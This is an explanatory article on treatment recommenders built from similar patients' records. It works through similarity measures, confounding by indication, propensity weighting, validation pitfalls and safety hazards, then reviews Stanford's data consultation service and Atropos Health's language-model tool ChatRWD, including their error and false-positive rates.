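# Clinical decision support that suggests treatment from similar patients: data, testing, monitoring and interpretation

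## How a recommender based on similar patients works, and what can go wrong

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient while they are making a decision. Much of it follows rules that experts wrote in advance, such as warning a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. A recommender based on similar patients instead uses the records of past patients. It finds those who most resemble the patient now being treated (the index patient), groups them into a similar-patient cohort, and compares how its members fared on different treatments.

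The main reason to use such a recommender is that treatment guidelines leave many people out. Guidelines rest largely on clinical trials, which typically exclude patients with several illnesses at once. A 78-year-old with heart failure, diabetes and failing kidneys may have no close match in the relevant trial but several hundred in the hospital's own records. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside*, which lays out a framework for such software, makes this argument but adds that the records should supplement trials and guidelines, not replace them.

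Software of this kind can do three different things. The first is to display what happened to similar patients. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* (Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian tool that retrieves the pain and disability scores that the 50 most similar patients had a year after back surgery. The registry contains only people who had an operation, so the tool can show a patient how others did after surgery but not how they would have done without it.

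Estimating outcomes under each treatment is harder, because the software has to predict how the same patient would do on drug A and on drug B. Recommending one treatment also requires a judgement about which outcomes matter. A drug that lowers blood pressure a little more but causes more falls may be better for some patients and worse for others. *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system*, which covers hospital in-patients with schizophrenia spectrum disorders, sorts outcomes into good and poor at a fixed threshold when it scores its algorithms, and choosing that threshold is a small value judgement. In practice the three outputs are hard to keep separate. A display that puts two treatments side by side with a success rate under each will work as a recommendation, even if it isn't labelled as one.

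The idea goes back to around 1970. Rubinstein (1970), in *Estimating Prognosis with the Aid of a Conversational-Mode Computer Program*, a medical thesis at Yale, described a computer library of 678 lung cancer patients first treated at two Connecticut hospitals between 1953 and 1959. A doctor typed in a new patient's details, and the program printed how many library patients shared them, which treatments those patients had received, and how many were still alive at intervals from three months to five years. Rubinstein published the work in 1972 with Alvan Feinstein and Walter Ramshaw, and they wrote that a doctor could use it "without delegating any of the prerogatives of clinical judgment to the computer". At Duke University, Rosati, McNeer and colleagues (1975), in *A new information system for medical practice*, reported a data bank of more than 3,000 patients with suspected or documented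 coronary heart disease. Duke followed them up at six months, at a year and then annually, and a doctor could get a printed report on the experience of similar patients, much like a laboratory result.

### From a record to a piece of advice

The work begins with a decision point, a dated moment in a patient's record when a treatment choice was open. Epidemiologists call it time zero. Data describing the patient must come from before that moment, and outcomes from after it. Mistakes here can reverse a result. Baumeister, Leiva-Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research*, give hormone replacement therapy as the classic case. Studies that included women who had already been on hormones for some time suggested that the treatment protected the heart. But these women had tolerated the treatment, while those who ran into trouble early had stopped taking it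 or had a heart attack before the study began. Randomised trials later disproved the benefit, and so did studies of records that counted only new users.

Duke's early work has a subtler version of the problem. In *The Nature of Treatment Selection in Coronary Artery Disease*, McNeer, Starmer and colleagues (1974) compared 402 heart patients treated with drugs with 379 who had bypass surgery. They measured follow-up from the day of the catheter examination for the drug patients, but from the day of the operation, up to four months later, for the surgical patients. They therefore counted a patient who died while waiting for surgery as a death in the drug group. The team knew that follow-up should ideally start when doctors choose the treatment, and it is unclear how much their method distorted the results. A recommender that set start dates the same way would repeat the problem for every index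 patient.

Next, the software needs a description of each patient at the decision point, including age, diagnoses, test results and current drugs. The hospital records that supply this information contain gaps and errors, some of their codes serve purposes other than care, and important facts often appear only in free-text notes.

A similarity measure then turns two patients' descriptions into a number that says how alike they are. Take an index patient aged 60 with a systolic blood pressure of 150, and a past patient aged 63 with a pressure of 154. Euclidean distance treats the two as points on a map and measures the straight line between them:

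√((60 − 63)² + (150 − 154)²) = √(9 + 16) = 5

A smaller number means a closer match. If the comparison also includes creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, at 80 micromoles per litre in the index patient and 120 in the past patient, the distance jumps from 5 to about 40. American laboratories report creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, where the same two values are roughly 0.9 and 1.4, and in those units the distance stays close to 5, even though the patients are the same. Developers therefore usually rescale every feature first, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a typical difference in creatinine counts as much as a typical difference in age.

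Jaccard distance can be used for yes-or-no features. Suppose the index patient has high blood pressure, diabetes and gout, while the past patient has high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. Between them they have four conditions and share two, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4 = 0.5, and their Jaccard distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Conditions that neither patient has do not count, which is sensible, since two people are not alike just because neither has malaria.

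Neither formula determines which features should get the most weight, because that depends on the question. In *Prognostic Data-Driven Clinical Decision Support* (2011), Rinott, Carmeli and colleagues studied the records of 1,771 people with high blood pressure. They found that a patient's age was informative about which treatment doctors had chosen, but told them almost nothing about whether it had worked. They therefore built four distance measures, one for predicting the doctors' choice and one for predicting success under each of three treatments. Later systems learn their weights from data in more elaborate ways. Cosine similarity, another formula, compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, so it rates two patients as a perfect match even if every value for one is double the other's. *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity* (2026)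 gives a small example in which cosine similarity scores one pair of patients at 0.894 and another pair, which might seem more alike, at only 0.745.

Similar symptoms are not enough to make two patients comparable, whatever distance formula the recommender uses. Two patients may both have a blood pressure of 150, one of them untreated and the other already on three drugs. Both may have "kidney disease" on their list of conditions, which Jaccard distance counts as a match even if one has slightly raised creatinine and the other is on dialysis. A drug that worked well for the cohort is no use to an index patient who is allergic to it. The features must therefore include severity and prior treatment, and the recommender must rule out treatments with contraindications (reasons why a treatment would harm the patient) before any comparison starts. For the same reason, *Bringing cohort studies to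 the bedside* recommends leaving out past patients who had no real choice of treatment. The Norwegian tool sets hard limits on the features its makers consider crucial. Sex must match exactly, age must be within five years and the disability score must be within five points. The distance formula then ranks only the patients who meet these limits.

Forming the cohort requires deciding how similar patients must be to the index patient. Rubinstein calculated how few patients would match on even four properties. Four age bands, two sexes, five degrees of tumour spread and five tumour types give 4 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 200 combinations, so a library of 678 patients has an average of between three and four people for each. The program's initial description used 14 properties and seldom matched anyone. The doctor then loosened it by hand, for instance by replacing an exact age with a range, merging "recent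 cough" into "bronchial symptoms", or dropping a property.

Bigger libraries reduce the problem but don't remove it. Joakimsen and colleagues chose 50 similar patients per case after discussion between computer scientists and surgeons, and the tool found all 50 for 97% of its test cases. But if 30 of those 50 patients do well, the 95% confidence interval around that 60% success rate is about 46% to 74%. If the 50 were split evenly between two treatments, the success rates would have to differ by about 27 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

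The next step is to compare outcomes by treatment within the cohort, where chance can mislead more than most people expect. In *Clinical Judgment and Statistics*, Lee, McNeer and colleagues (1980) took 1,073 heart patients from the Duke data bank who had all received drug treatment, split them at random into two groups, and pretended that the groups had received different treatments. Overall survival was the same in both groups, as it should have been. They then narrowed the comparison, as a doctor looking for similar patients would, to the 298 patients with disease in three vessels, an abnormally contracting heart and no history of heart failure. Three-year survival was 60% in one group and 80% in the other, and statistical adjustment for the patients' other characteristics did not remove the difference. A busy recommender makes many comparisons, because it makes a new one for every index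 patient. If each test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten comparisons and 64% for twenty.

Finally, the software presents the result. A percentage alone is the worst way to do this, because the clinician also needs the number of patients behind each figure and its margin of error. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* also proposes showing the relevant guideline and any trial evidence alongside the result, so that the clinician can see any conflict between them. It describes inconclusive results as worth showing too.

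### Confounding by indication

More data reduces errors due to chance, but it does not reduce a worse problem. Suppose a hospital has treated 200 people for the same disease, 100 with drug A and 100 with drug B, and has recorded how many did well.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Severe disease | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All patients | 80 of 100 (80%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

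Drug A had much better results overall, but drug B did better among both mild and severe patients. This happened because doctors gave A mostly to people with mild disease, who tend to do well on any treatment, and B mostly to people with severe disease. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome, so the treatment can look better or worse than it is because of how sick its patients were to begin with.

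Suppose a recommender matches on age, sex and diagnosis but not on severity. For an index patient with severe disease, the cohort contains all 200 people, and the screen shows that 80% did well on drug A and 59% on drug B. The recommender therefore suggests drug A, but among patients with severe disease, 40% did well on drug A and 50% on drug B.

To correct the comparison, ask how each drug would have done if both had gone to the same mix of patients. Half of the 200 had mild disease and half had severe disease. Drug A's corrected rate is therefore the average of 90% and 40%, which is 65%, and drug B's is the average of 95% and 50%, which is 72.5%. The order has flipped. (For the index patient with severe disease, the figures to show are still 40% and 50%. And with only 20 severe patients on drug A, that particular gap could easily be luck.)

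Real patients differ in dozens of ways, so a two-row table is not enough. One method is matching, which pairs each patient on one drug with a similar patient on the other and discards the rest. In the example, it would yield about 20 mild pairs and 20 severe pairs, give 65% and 72.5% on average, and discard 120 of the 200 patients.

Another method uses the propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a given treatment. Here the propensity score for drug A is 0.8 for mild patients and 0.2 for severe ones. The score is convenient because it reduces many characteristics to a single number, which analysts can match on, as *The Challenges and Opportunities of Pharmacoepidemiology in Bone Diseases* explains, or use for weighting. Weighting counts each patient as one divided by the probability of the treatment they got. A mild patient on A counts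 as 1/0.8 = 1.25 people and a severe patient on A as 1/0.2 = 5 people. The 72 mild successes become 90 and the 8 severe successes become 40, which gives 130 successes out of a weighted 200, or 65% again.

The corrected rate is less reliable when a few patients carry large weights. Each severe patient on drug A now stands for five people, so one extra success among them would raise the drug's corrected rate by 2.5 points. If no severe patient had received drug A, there would be no outcomes to weight. The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that patients like the index patient must have received each treatment being compared. Rinott and colleagues give the extreme example of a hospital where every man got one treatment and every woman got the other. No amount of data from that hospital can show how a woman would do on the men's treatment.

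Their own data were fairly close to this. They could correctly predict the doctors' choice of treatment 85% of the time from a patient's ten nearest neighbours, so the treatment groups contained quite different patients. They therefore predicted the outcome only for the treatment that similar patients usually got. This is an honest solution, but it gives up comparing treatments, which is the purpose of a recommender.

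All these corrections can adjust only for what is in the record. Without the severity column, the data in the example show 80% against 59%, and no matching or weighting can recover the 65% against 72.5%. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, notes that some epidemiologists have called confounding by indication "intractable". The choice of treatment depends on how the doctor expects the patient to do, and that expectation can rest on things that never reach the database, such as the patient looking frail or having nobody at home to help with injections. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* points out that comparing two active drugs tends to be safer than comparing a drug with no treatment, because people on either drug at least needed one. This reduces confounding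 by indication but does not eliminate it.

Doctors' choices of treatment may be less random than they look. In 1974, McNeer and colleagues argued that the choice between drugs and surgery for heart disease was close to random, and called the two groups of patients "remarkably similar". But 21 of the 89 characteristics they compared differed significantly between the groups, when chance alone would produce four or five, and the surgical patients had worse chest pain. Two-year survival stayed the same in both groups after the team corrected for these 21 differences. This suggests that those differences did not distort the comparison, but characteristics that Duke had not recorded could still have done so.

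Two checks can help detect differences between treatment groups that a method has missed. The first is a negative control, which is a treatment and an outcome known to be unrelated. If a method reports that drug A prevents broken wrists when it could not possibly do so, the patients who received the drug still differ from those who did not in some way the method hasn't accounted for. Running many such controls shows how often the method reports false effects. For the second check, *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) proposes showing a clinician pairs of patients who look alike in the record but received different treatments, and asking why. If the recorded facts match, the clinician has to name something outside them. This can reveal which variable is missing, but a recommender can't use that variable until someone starts recording it.

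### Testing on patients outside the training data

Nearly every system performs well on the data used to build it. A recommender based on similar patients does so because the closest match to anyone in its library is that same person, whose outcome is already on file. A held-out test avoids this by scoring the system on patients whose records were not used to build it. Joakimsen and colleagues also trained a model to predict disability a year after surgery on a scale from 0 to 100, using 80% of their cases to build it and the other 20% to test it. For slipped discs, the average error was 10.9 points on the training cases and 11.3 on the test cases. This small gap suggests that the model had learned general patterns and had not just memorised individual patients.

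Leakage invalidates such a test by letting information from the test patients, or from after the decision point, into the system, which inflates its score. For example, a diagnosis coded at discharge may reflect the result of the treatment, even though the system uses it to describe the patient before treatment. Leakage can also occur when patients appear in the data more than once. The Norwegian registry counts a second operation after 90 days as a new case, and splitting data like that by case rather than by person can put the same patient in both the training and test sets.

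Leaks can also be small and easy to overlook. Joakimsen and colleagues correctly rescaled their features with averages from the training cases alone, but they took the weights for their similarity measure from the model's behaviour on the test cases. This leak matters little in their study because they tested the measure only on how close its matches were. It would matter more in a system whose score depended on patients' outcomes.

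A system that gives probabilities should also be well calibrated, meaning that its predictions match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of patients with a predicted 70% chance of doing well should do well. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that gave every patient the average success rate would be well calibrated but useless for choosing a treatment. The Norwegian models were well calibrated but explained only 27% to 31% of the variation in disability. A model can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. The Norwegian models underestimated improvement among people whose first language was not Norwegian, by 4.3 points on average for spinal stenosis. The team considers this acceptable because it is below the scale's measurement error of around 6 points.

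The most serious limit of a held-out test is that each past patient received only one treatment, so researchers can check the prediction for that treatment but not what would have happened on the other one. Rinott and colleagues listed this as an unsolved problem for the whole approach. Their outcome predictions were right for 66% of the patients whose treatment they had predicted correctly and with some confidence. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for about 57%, if success rates among those patients matched the rates in their treatment groups.

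Many developers fall back on concordance, the share of cases in which a system's advice matches what clinicians chose. Concordance is easy to compute, but it measures how well the system imitates clinicians. Rinott and colleagues reached 85% concordance in predicting doctors' choices, and they say explicitly that the customary treatment is not necessarily the best.

### A safety checklist

A system can pass its tests and still do harm in use. In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) list the ways this can happen with medical software that learns from data, and provide quality control questions. They had mostly diagnostic software in mind, but the list fits recommenders well.

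| Hazard | What happens | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset shift | Today's patients differ from those in the training data | Have the developers tested the system in other places, populations and record systems? Who watches for drift? |
| Insensitivity to impact | The system treats a grave error and a trivial one alike | Does it err on the side of caution where the harm would be serious? |
| Unsafe failure | The system gives advice on thin or missing information | Does it estimate its own confidence, and lower it for unusual patients? |
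| Automation complacency | Clinicians stop checking a system that is usually right | How do clinicians find out how certain the advice is? |
| Reinforcement of outmoded practice | Old records keep favouring what medicine has dropped | How does the system cope with a sudden change in practice? |
| Self-fulfilling prediction | Advice changes treatment, and the results then seem to confirm the advice | Which existing habits does the system reinforce? |

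Dataset shift can occur when a system moves to another hospital, or over time at the same one. Challen and colleagues cite models that predicted acute kidney injury from health records and produced more false alarms as the condition became less common over the years.

A search for nearest neighbours can fail unsafely because it always returns patients, even when none are similar. For example, a search for the 50 patients closest to a pregnant woman in a database of men would return 50 men. The remedy is to set a maximum distance beyond which the system declines to answer. In the Norwegian tool, 3% of test cases had fewer than 50 acceptable matches, and these cases should carry a warning.

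Insensitivity to impact, where a system ignores how serious its errors are, arises partly from what developers choose to measure. Dermatologists deliberately over-diagnose cancer in doubtful moles, which saves lives but lowers their accuracy. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) describes software that was more accurate than clinicians across skin disorders overall but missed more of the malignant ones. A recommender makes the same mistake if it prefers a drug with good results in 80% of patients and a few fatal bleeds to one with good results in 78% and no fatal bleeds.

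Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and stop looking for contrary evidence. Researchers have measured automation bias in experiments on clinicians. Complacency is worst when the system has been reliable and people are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift, conditions that are common in hospitals. Challen suggests making a comparison of clinicians with and without the software a standard part of testing it.

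Challen and colleagues also list "black box" decision-making as a hazard, where nobody can inspect the reasons for a prediction. Recommenders based on similar patients have an advantage here because a clinician can open the cohort and see who is in it. But in the example of the two drugs, a clinician could read all 200 records and still miss the problem if they did not include severity.

Because it relies on past patients, a recommender reinforces outdated practice. When regulators withdraw a drug, someone can change a written rule the same afternoon, but a recommender may have no records on the replacement. A new drug has no past patients, so the recommender can never rank it first, however good it is.

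Self-fulfilling prediction is harder to notice from inside a hospital. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts certain cancer patients will do badly. Doctors therefore offer them palliative care instead of trying to cure them, and their early deaths enter the next round of training data and seem to confirm the prediction. Recommenders that update on their own results can create the same loop, and they also reduce the overlap between treatment groups that they depend on. If a system recommends drug A to severe patients and doctors comply, then within a few years hardly any recent severe patients will have taken drug B, and nobody can repeat the comparison to find out whether the advice was wrong.

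## Stanford's consultation service, which answered questions from past patients' records

In early 2010, doctors at a Stanford University children's hospital admitted a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. Her kidneys and pancreas were severely inflamed, which put her at risk of blood clots. An anticoagulant would help prevent clots but make bleeding more likely, and she needed a kidney biopsy. Her rheumatologist, Jennifer Frankovich, could find no studies of anticoagulants for children in this situation. According to Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford (2011), the colleagues she consulted thought the girl probably didn't need the drug, but they had little evidence.

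Frankovich had access to a research database of the hospital's records. In under four hours she searched the records of 98 children with lupus, treated between 2004 and 2009, for words such as "thrombus" and "blood clot", and read the surrounding sentences to check that they were relevant. Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, reported these results:

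| Children with lupus | Had a clot | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 of 98 (10%) | |
| Heavy protein loss in urine at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
| Heavy protein loss for over 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 (12%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The relative risk is the rate of clots in children with a complication divided by the rate in children without it. The team gave the girl an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission because of these figures. She had no clot, and the drug did not harm her.

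The search showed that clots were common among children with the patient's complications, which the doctor's colleagues had missed. But only eight children had pancreatitis. Five of them had clots, a rate of 63% with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 91%. The published relative risks are also hard to reproduce. Clots occurred in 7 of the 23 children with lasting protein loss and 3 of the other 75, which gives a ratio of 7.6. That is about half the reported 14.7, and the article doesn't explain the difference.

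A bigger cohort would have narrowed the intervals but would not have shown whether to give an anticoagulant. That decision depends on how likely a clot is, how much the drug reduces that likelihood, and how many serious bleeds it causes. Frankovich measured only the likelihood of a clot and did not compare children who had taken anticoagulants with children who had not.

Treatment can distort even a simple count like this one. The girl had antiphospholipid antibodies, which promote clotting, but they seemed to make no difference in this cohort. The hospital gave every patient with the antibodies aspirin, which helps prevent clots, so the aspirin may have masked their effect, or they may have been harmless in these children.

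Her doctors admitted that "we may never really know" whether they had made the right choice. Standen (2015) reported in *Big Data Not A Cure-All In Medicine* that the hospital had stopped doing such searches because a doctor might use the wrong search terms, the software might have bugs, or the records might contain transcription errors. Frankovich agreed that the searches were too risky without a proper system.

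### The green button

Christopher Longhurst, one of Frankovich's co-authors, proposed such a system with two Stanford colleagues, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah, in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014). A doctor would press a button in a patient's electronic record, and software would summarise how similar patients had done on each treatment. Stanford Medicine's *On the button* (2016) illustrates the idea with Vera, an invented 55-year-old woman of Vietnamese descent who has asthma and high blood pressure. Trials of blood pressure drugs have enrolled few people with asthma, so her doctor has no guideline that fits. The button would return results from perhaps 25, 100 or 1,000 patients like her within minutes.

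Shah accurately described the output as "the outcomes of the best guesses of 100 of your colleagues", but a plain summary of those outcomes could be confounded by indication.

Shah also worried that pressing the button would return nothing, because finding matches for unusual patients takes a very large pool of records and hospitals are reluctant to share theirs. To get around this, a hospital can send others a description of the patients it wants and receive only summary statistics in return.

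When the records still could not show which of two accepted treatments was better, the proposal was to alternate them, giving treatment A to one patient and treatment B to the next similar patient. The doctor's judgement, which is the source of confounding by indication, would then no longer decide who got which drug. Strict alternation is weaker than random assignment, because a doctor who knows that B comes next can hold back a frail patient. A team that included a Stanford statistician had already tried the randomised version on two insulin regimens.

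### From a question to a report

Stanford ran its service from 2017 to 2019 with a team of people instead of self-service software. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argued in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that hospital records and the methods for analysing them were too limited for such software, and that the work needed an "expert in the loop". Columbia University started a similar pilot in 2019, which *Data Consult Service* (2021) describes.

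A consultation began with an email from a doctor. A physician trained in informatics then interviewed the doctor and restated the question in five parts: population, intervention, comparator, outcome and timeframe. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues call this the PICOT formulation in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service*.

Gombar and colleagues give an example of how much this step involves. A doctor asked whether patients with a first, mildly raised result on a free light chain test go on to develop cancer. (Free light chains are fragments of antibodies, and high levels can be a sign of blood cancer.) The team had to decide what counted as mildly raised (2.1 to 5.0 for one type of chain and 2.7 to 5.0 for the other), which other tests had to be normal, and which diagnosis codes counted as blood cancer. It then compared 760 patients who had raised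 results with 1,012 who had normal results. The raised group fared significantly worse, even after propensity score matching.

Small choices in such a definition can change the answer. The published definition excludes people with a previous blood cancer from the raised group, but excludes people with any previous cancer from the normal group. This may be loose wording. If the analysts applied it literally, the raised group could have contained more people who had already had chemotherapy, which can cause blood cancer.

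Next, a data specialist built the cohort with a search engine designed to search patient timelines for events in a given order, such as a stroke followed by an irregular heartbeat one to five years later. The specialist could search Stanford's own records of 3.1 million people or two sets of American insurance claims, MarketScan (124 million people) and Optum (53 million). The claims contain no laboratory results, so the team could not have used them to answer the light chain question. The team later began running searches during the intake interview, so that a doctor whose definition matched hardly anyone could broaden it right away. The specialist could also open anonymised timelines to check that a definition had picked out the right people.

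When the question compared treatments, a data scientist matched patients in two ways. What the team called simple matching used only age, sex, length of record and year of entry into the cohort. It measured similarity by Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the features and also allows for features that rise and fall together:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y))

Here x and y are the two patients' lists of values, and S is a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features is linked. Suppose age and length of record have a correlation of 0.5. If one patient is one standard deviation older than another and has a record one standard deviation longer, the distance is 1.15. If the older patient's record is one standard deviation shorter instead, the distance is 2, because that combination is less common. Euclidean distance would be 1.41 for both pairs. The team set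 a maximum distance, called a caliper, and did not match patients who were farther apart than that.

The other method matched patients on a propensity score, which a statistical model estimated from counts of their earlier diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions. This used far more of a patient's history than simple matching. But the model did not use laboratory results or doctors' notes, so it could miss severity recorded only there.

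Each report gave the results of both methods. Shah wrote in *It is time to learn from patients like mine*, a 2019 slide deck with the same title as the article, that the two methods agreed 79% of the time. When they disagreed, the doctor could at least see from the report that the answer depended on how the analysts had matched patients.

The report also included the original question, the reformulated question, the make-up of the cohort and an interpretation of the results. The team went through the report with the doctor in person, much as a colleague would when giving a second opinion.

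Callahan and colleagues estimate that one full-time informatics physician, two full-time data specialists and a data scientist working one day a week could handle up to 20 consultations a week. Staff would cost $505,000 a year, and data and computing another $70,000, or about $550 per consultation if the team handles 20 every week. At ten a week, each consultation would cost about $1,100, and the pilot's first 100 requests arrived much more slowly than ten a week.

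The median turnaround was five days, and the team finished 71 of 83 consultations within ten days. As it built up reusable definitions and faster code, it returned 19 reports within 48 hours. A typical report would still have come too late for the girl with lupus, whose doctors had to decide within a day.

### What came of the first 100 requests

The first 100 requests came from 53 doctors, and the team completed 83. It could not complete the other 17 because the records lacked the necessary information, too few patients matched, nobody could define the cohort, or the question needed a type of study the service did not offer. Of the completed consultations, 48 only described what had happened to a group of patients, and 35 compared treatments.

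Ten consultations were classed as changing patient care, 52 as guiding further research and 17 as leading to follow-up analyses, with some counted more than once. Another 27 had no clear result. The first label is generous, because it means only that the doctor said at the debrief that the findings would alter the treatment of a current or future patient, and nobody checked whether they did.

None of the ten came from the consultations closest to what a treatment recommender does, which were the 29 on the outcomes of approved drugs and the four that compared treatments in understudied groups. Four came from questions about how the hospital managed a type of patient, three from questions about laboratory tests, two from questions about rare diseases and one from a question about prognosis. This mix differs from what the green button proposal might suggest.

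In one case, the team analysed about 16,000 results of a blood test for procalcitonin, a marker of bacterial infection, together with 29,000 blood cultures. Results above the hospital's cut-off were not associated with positive cultures. As a result, the hospital stopped using the test to decide whether to order a culture when doctors were considering stopping antibiotics. The analysis did not compare treatments, so confounding by indication was much less of a concern.

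Another case concerned a child with mononeuritis multiplex, a rare inflammation of several nerves. The team found 118 patients of similar age and listed their diagnoses before and after, and their treatments, which included steroids, antibiotics and painkillers. This information and further tests suggested that the child's illness was the after-effect of a virus. The child improved on steroids and went home. Armitage (2021), writing for Stanford in *Data-powered consult service shown to help doctors diagnose illness, guide treatments*, says instead that the similar cases showed that steroids worked. Callahan and colleagues describe no comparison that could have shown this, so a description of past patients seems to have become a recommendation in the retelling.

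Shah told Armitage that nearly all the doctors who used the service would recommend it to a colleague, and 24 of the 53 came back with another question. But they were volunteers who may have expected to find it useful, and Shah's slides list its effect on patients' health as an open question.

### Checking the answers

Nobody knew the right answers to the doctors' questions, so Callahan and colleagues first tested the service's methods on eight artificial datasets of 10,000 patients each. They gave each dataset a different combination of three settings, which were whether the treatment worked, whether a patient characteristic influenced who got the treatment, and whether the same characteristic influenced survival. With propensity score matching, the code found an effect in the four datasets that had one and no effect in the other four. In the two datasets where the characteristic influenced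 both treatment and survival, matching corrected for the confounding.

This tested the code well, but it was an easy test of the method because the artificial patients had a single confounding characteristic, which was always in the data.

Negative controls are a harder test because they use real patients. Callahan and colleagues took drugs paired with unrelated outcomes from the lists of two research projects, OMOP and EU-ADR, and ran each pair through the service's analysis of Stanford records.

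| Source of the pairs | Unrelated pairs | Enough Stanford patients | False positives | Expected at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMOP | 234 | 137 | 27 (20%) | about 7 |
| EU-ADR | 50 | 42 | 7 (17%) | about 2 |

The usual p-value threshold of 0.05 should produce false positives 5% of the time when there is no real effect. The service produced three to four times as many. A p-value accounts for chance, but not for differences between treatment groups that remain after matching. As the number of patients grows, the confidence interval narrows around the biased estimate, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

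Consider a doctor reading one report in which patients on drug A did significantly better than patients on drug B. A false positive rate of 20% does not mean that the finding has a 20% chance of being false. That chance also depends on how many of the questions doctors ask involve a real difference, and on how often the method detects one. Callahan and colleagues don't report the detection rate, so suppose that it is 80%. For 100 questions, the significant findings would then divide up like this:

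| | Real difference in 50 of 100 questions | Real difference in 20 of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate of 5% | 40 true, 2.5 false (6% false) | 16 true, 4 false (20% false) |
| False positive rate of 20% | 40 true, 10 false (20% false) | 16 true, 16 false (50% false) |

Under the less favourable assumptions, the finding is about as likely to be false as real. Many reports also covered several outcomes. With a 20% false positive rate and three independent outcomes that the treatments do not affect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

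The estimate applies only to comparisons of how soon an outcome occurs under different treatments, not to the descriptive reports that made up more than half of the service's work. In those comparisons, a p-value of 0.04 is only weak evidence of a difference. Statisticians can use the spread of results across negative controls, which are comparisons known to have no true effect, to widen the confidence intervals until only about 5% of the controls look significant. Callahan and colleagues measured the false positive rate but don't describe correcting individual reports this way.

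As a last check, the team reran treatment comparisons on other databases. They counted two results as agreeing if both were significant in the same direction, or if neither was significant. Results from Stanford and Optum agreed on 40 of 59 outcomes (68%), with 28 significant in both and 12 in neither. Results from Stanford and MarketScan agreed on 39 of 53 (74%), with 30 significant in both and nine in neither. A doctor would therefore have received a different result for roughly three outcomes in ten if the team had used another database.

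Callahan and colleagues point out that randomised trials agree with each other 67% to 87% of the time. This comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because two sets of medical records may share confounding by indication, which randomised trials avoid. If two databases each had a false positive rate of 20% and their errors were independent, a false effect would appear in both, in the same direction, only about 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5). But if doctors across the country give a drug mainly to sicker patients, it will look harmful in every database. The team also had to exclude comparisons with fewer than 100 patients or no overlap between the treatment groups. Comparisons for unusual patients, for whom doctors most need such a service, are the most likely to be excluded.

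### Atropos Health and automation

In late 2020, Gombar and Shah founded Atropos Health with Brigham Hyde to offer the service more widely. Stanford licensed its technology to the company and became a customer. Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Launching eConsult Service for Community Physicians* (2024) describes a plan to give doctors outside Stanford "Patients Like Mine" reports. In an example from Gombar, a woman previously treated for breast cancer developed an autoimmune disease and feared that a new drug might bring the cancer back. Among past cancer patients, those who started the drug had no more recurrences than those who did not, which reassured her. The result may well be right, but if doctors had avoided giving the drug to patients whose cancer seemed likely to return, it would have looked safe even if it was not.

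Atropos also began to automate the team's work. Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, tested ChatRWD, a program that uses a language model to handle much of the intake interview. The model restates a typed question in a structured form, picks definitions from a library and writes the search code. Conventional statistical software then runs the analysis on the records of 63 million Americans. The user can correct the restated question and the definitions before the study runs.

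Nine physicians graded ChatRWD's answers to 50 questions. They judged 58% to be relevant and backed by evidence, and 44% good enough to justify or change their practice. On questions that published research had not addressed, they judged 65% of ChatRWD's answers to be relevant and backed by evidence, compared with 9% for OpenEvidence, a program that summarises the medical literature.

Of ChatRWD's 47 answers, 21 came from a study that did not fully match the question, and nine of those mismatches were major. One study counted antibiotics as "migraine medications", and another included arm operations among leg operations. The program also sometimes mixed up "and" and "or" when combining drugs. A data specialist looking at a few patient timelines would probably catch such mistakes, but a busy doctor reading a finished summary might not.

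Many of the study's authors worked for Atropos, they chose questions that the program could in principle answer, and the graders knew which program had written each answer. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so their error rate is probably lower today.

By 2026 the company was producing more analyses than any team of people could check. *Atropos Health launches medical evidence library*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported in April that the company's library, Alexandria, held more than 33 million findings and that the company expected more than 2 billion by the end of the year. A team like Stanford's, checking 20 a week, would need over 30,000 years to check 33 million. Atropos Health announced the same month that AI reviews everything in the library, while human experts review an answer when a user asks.

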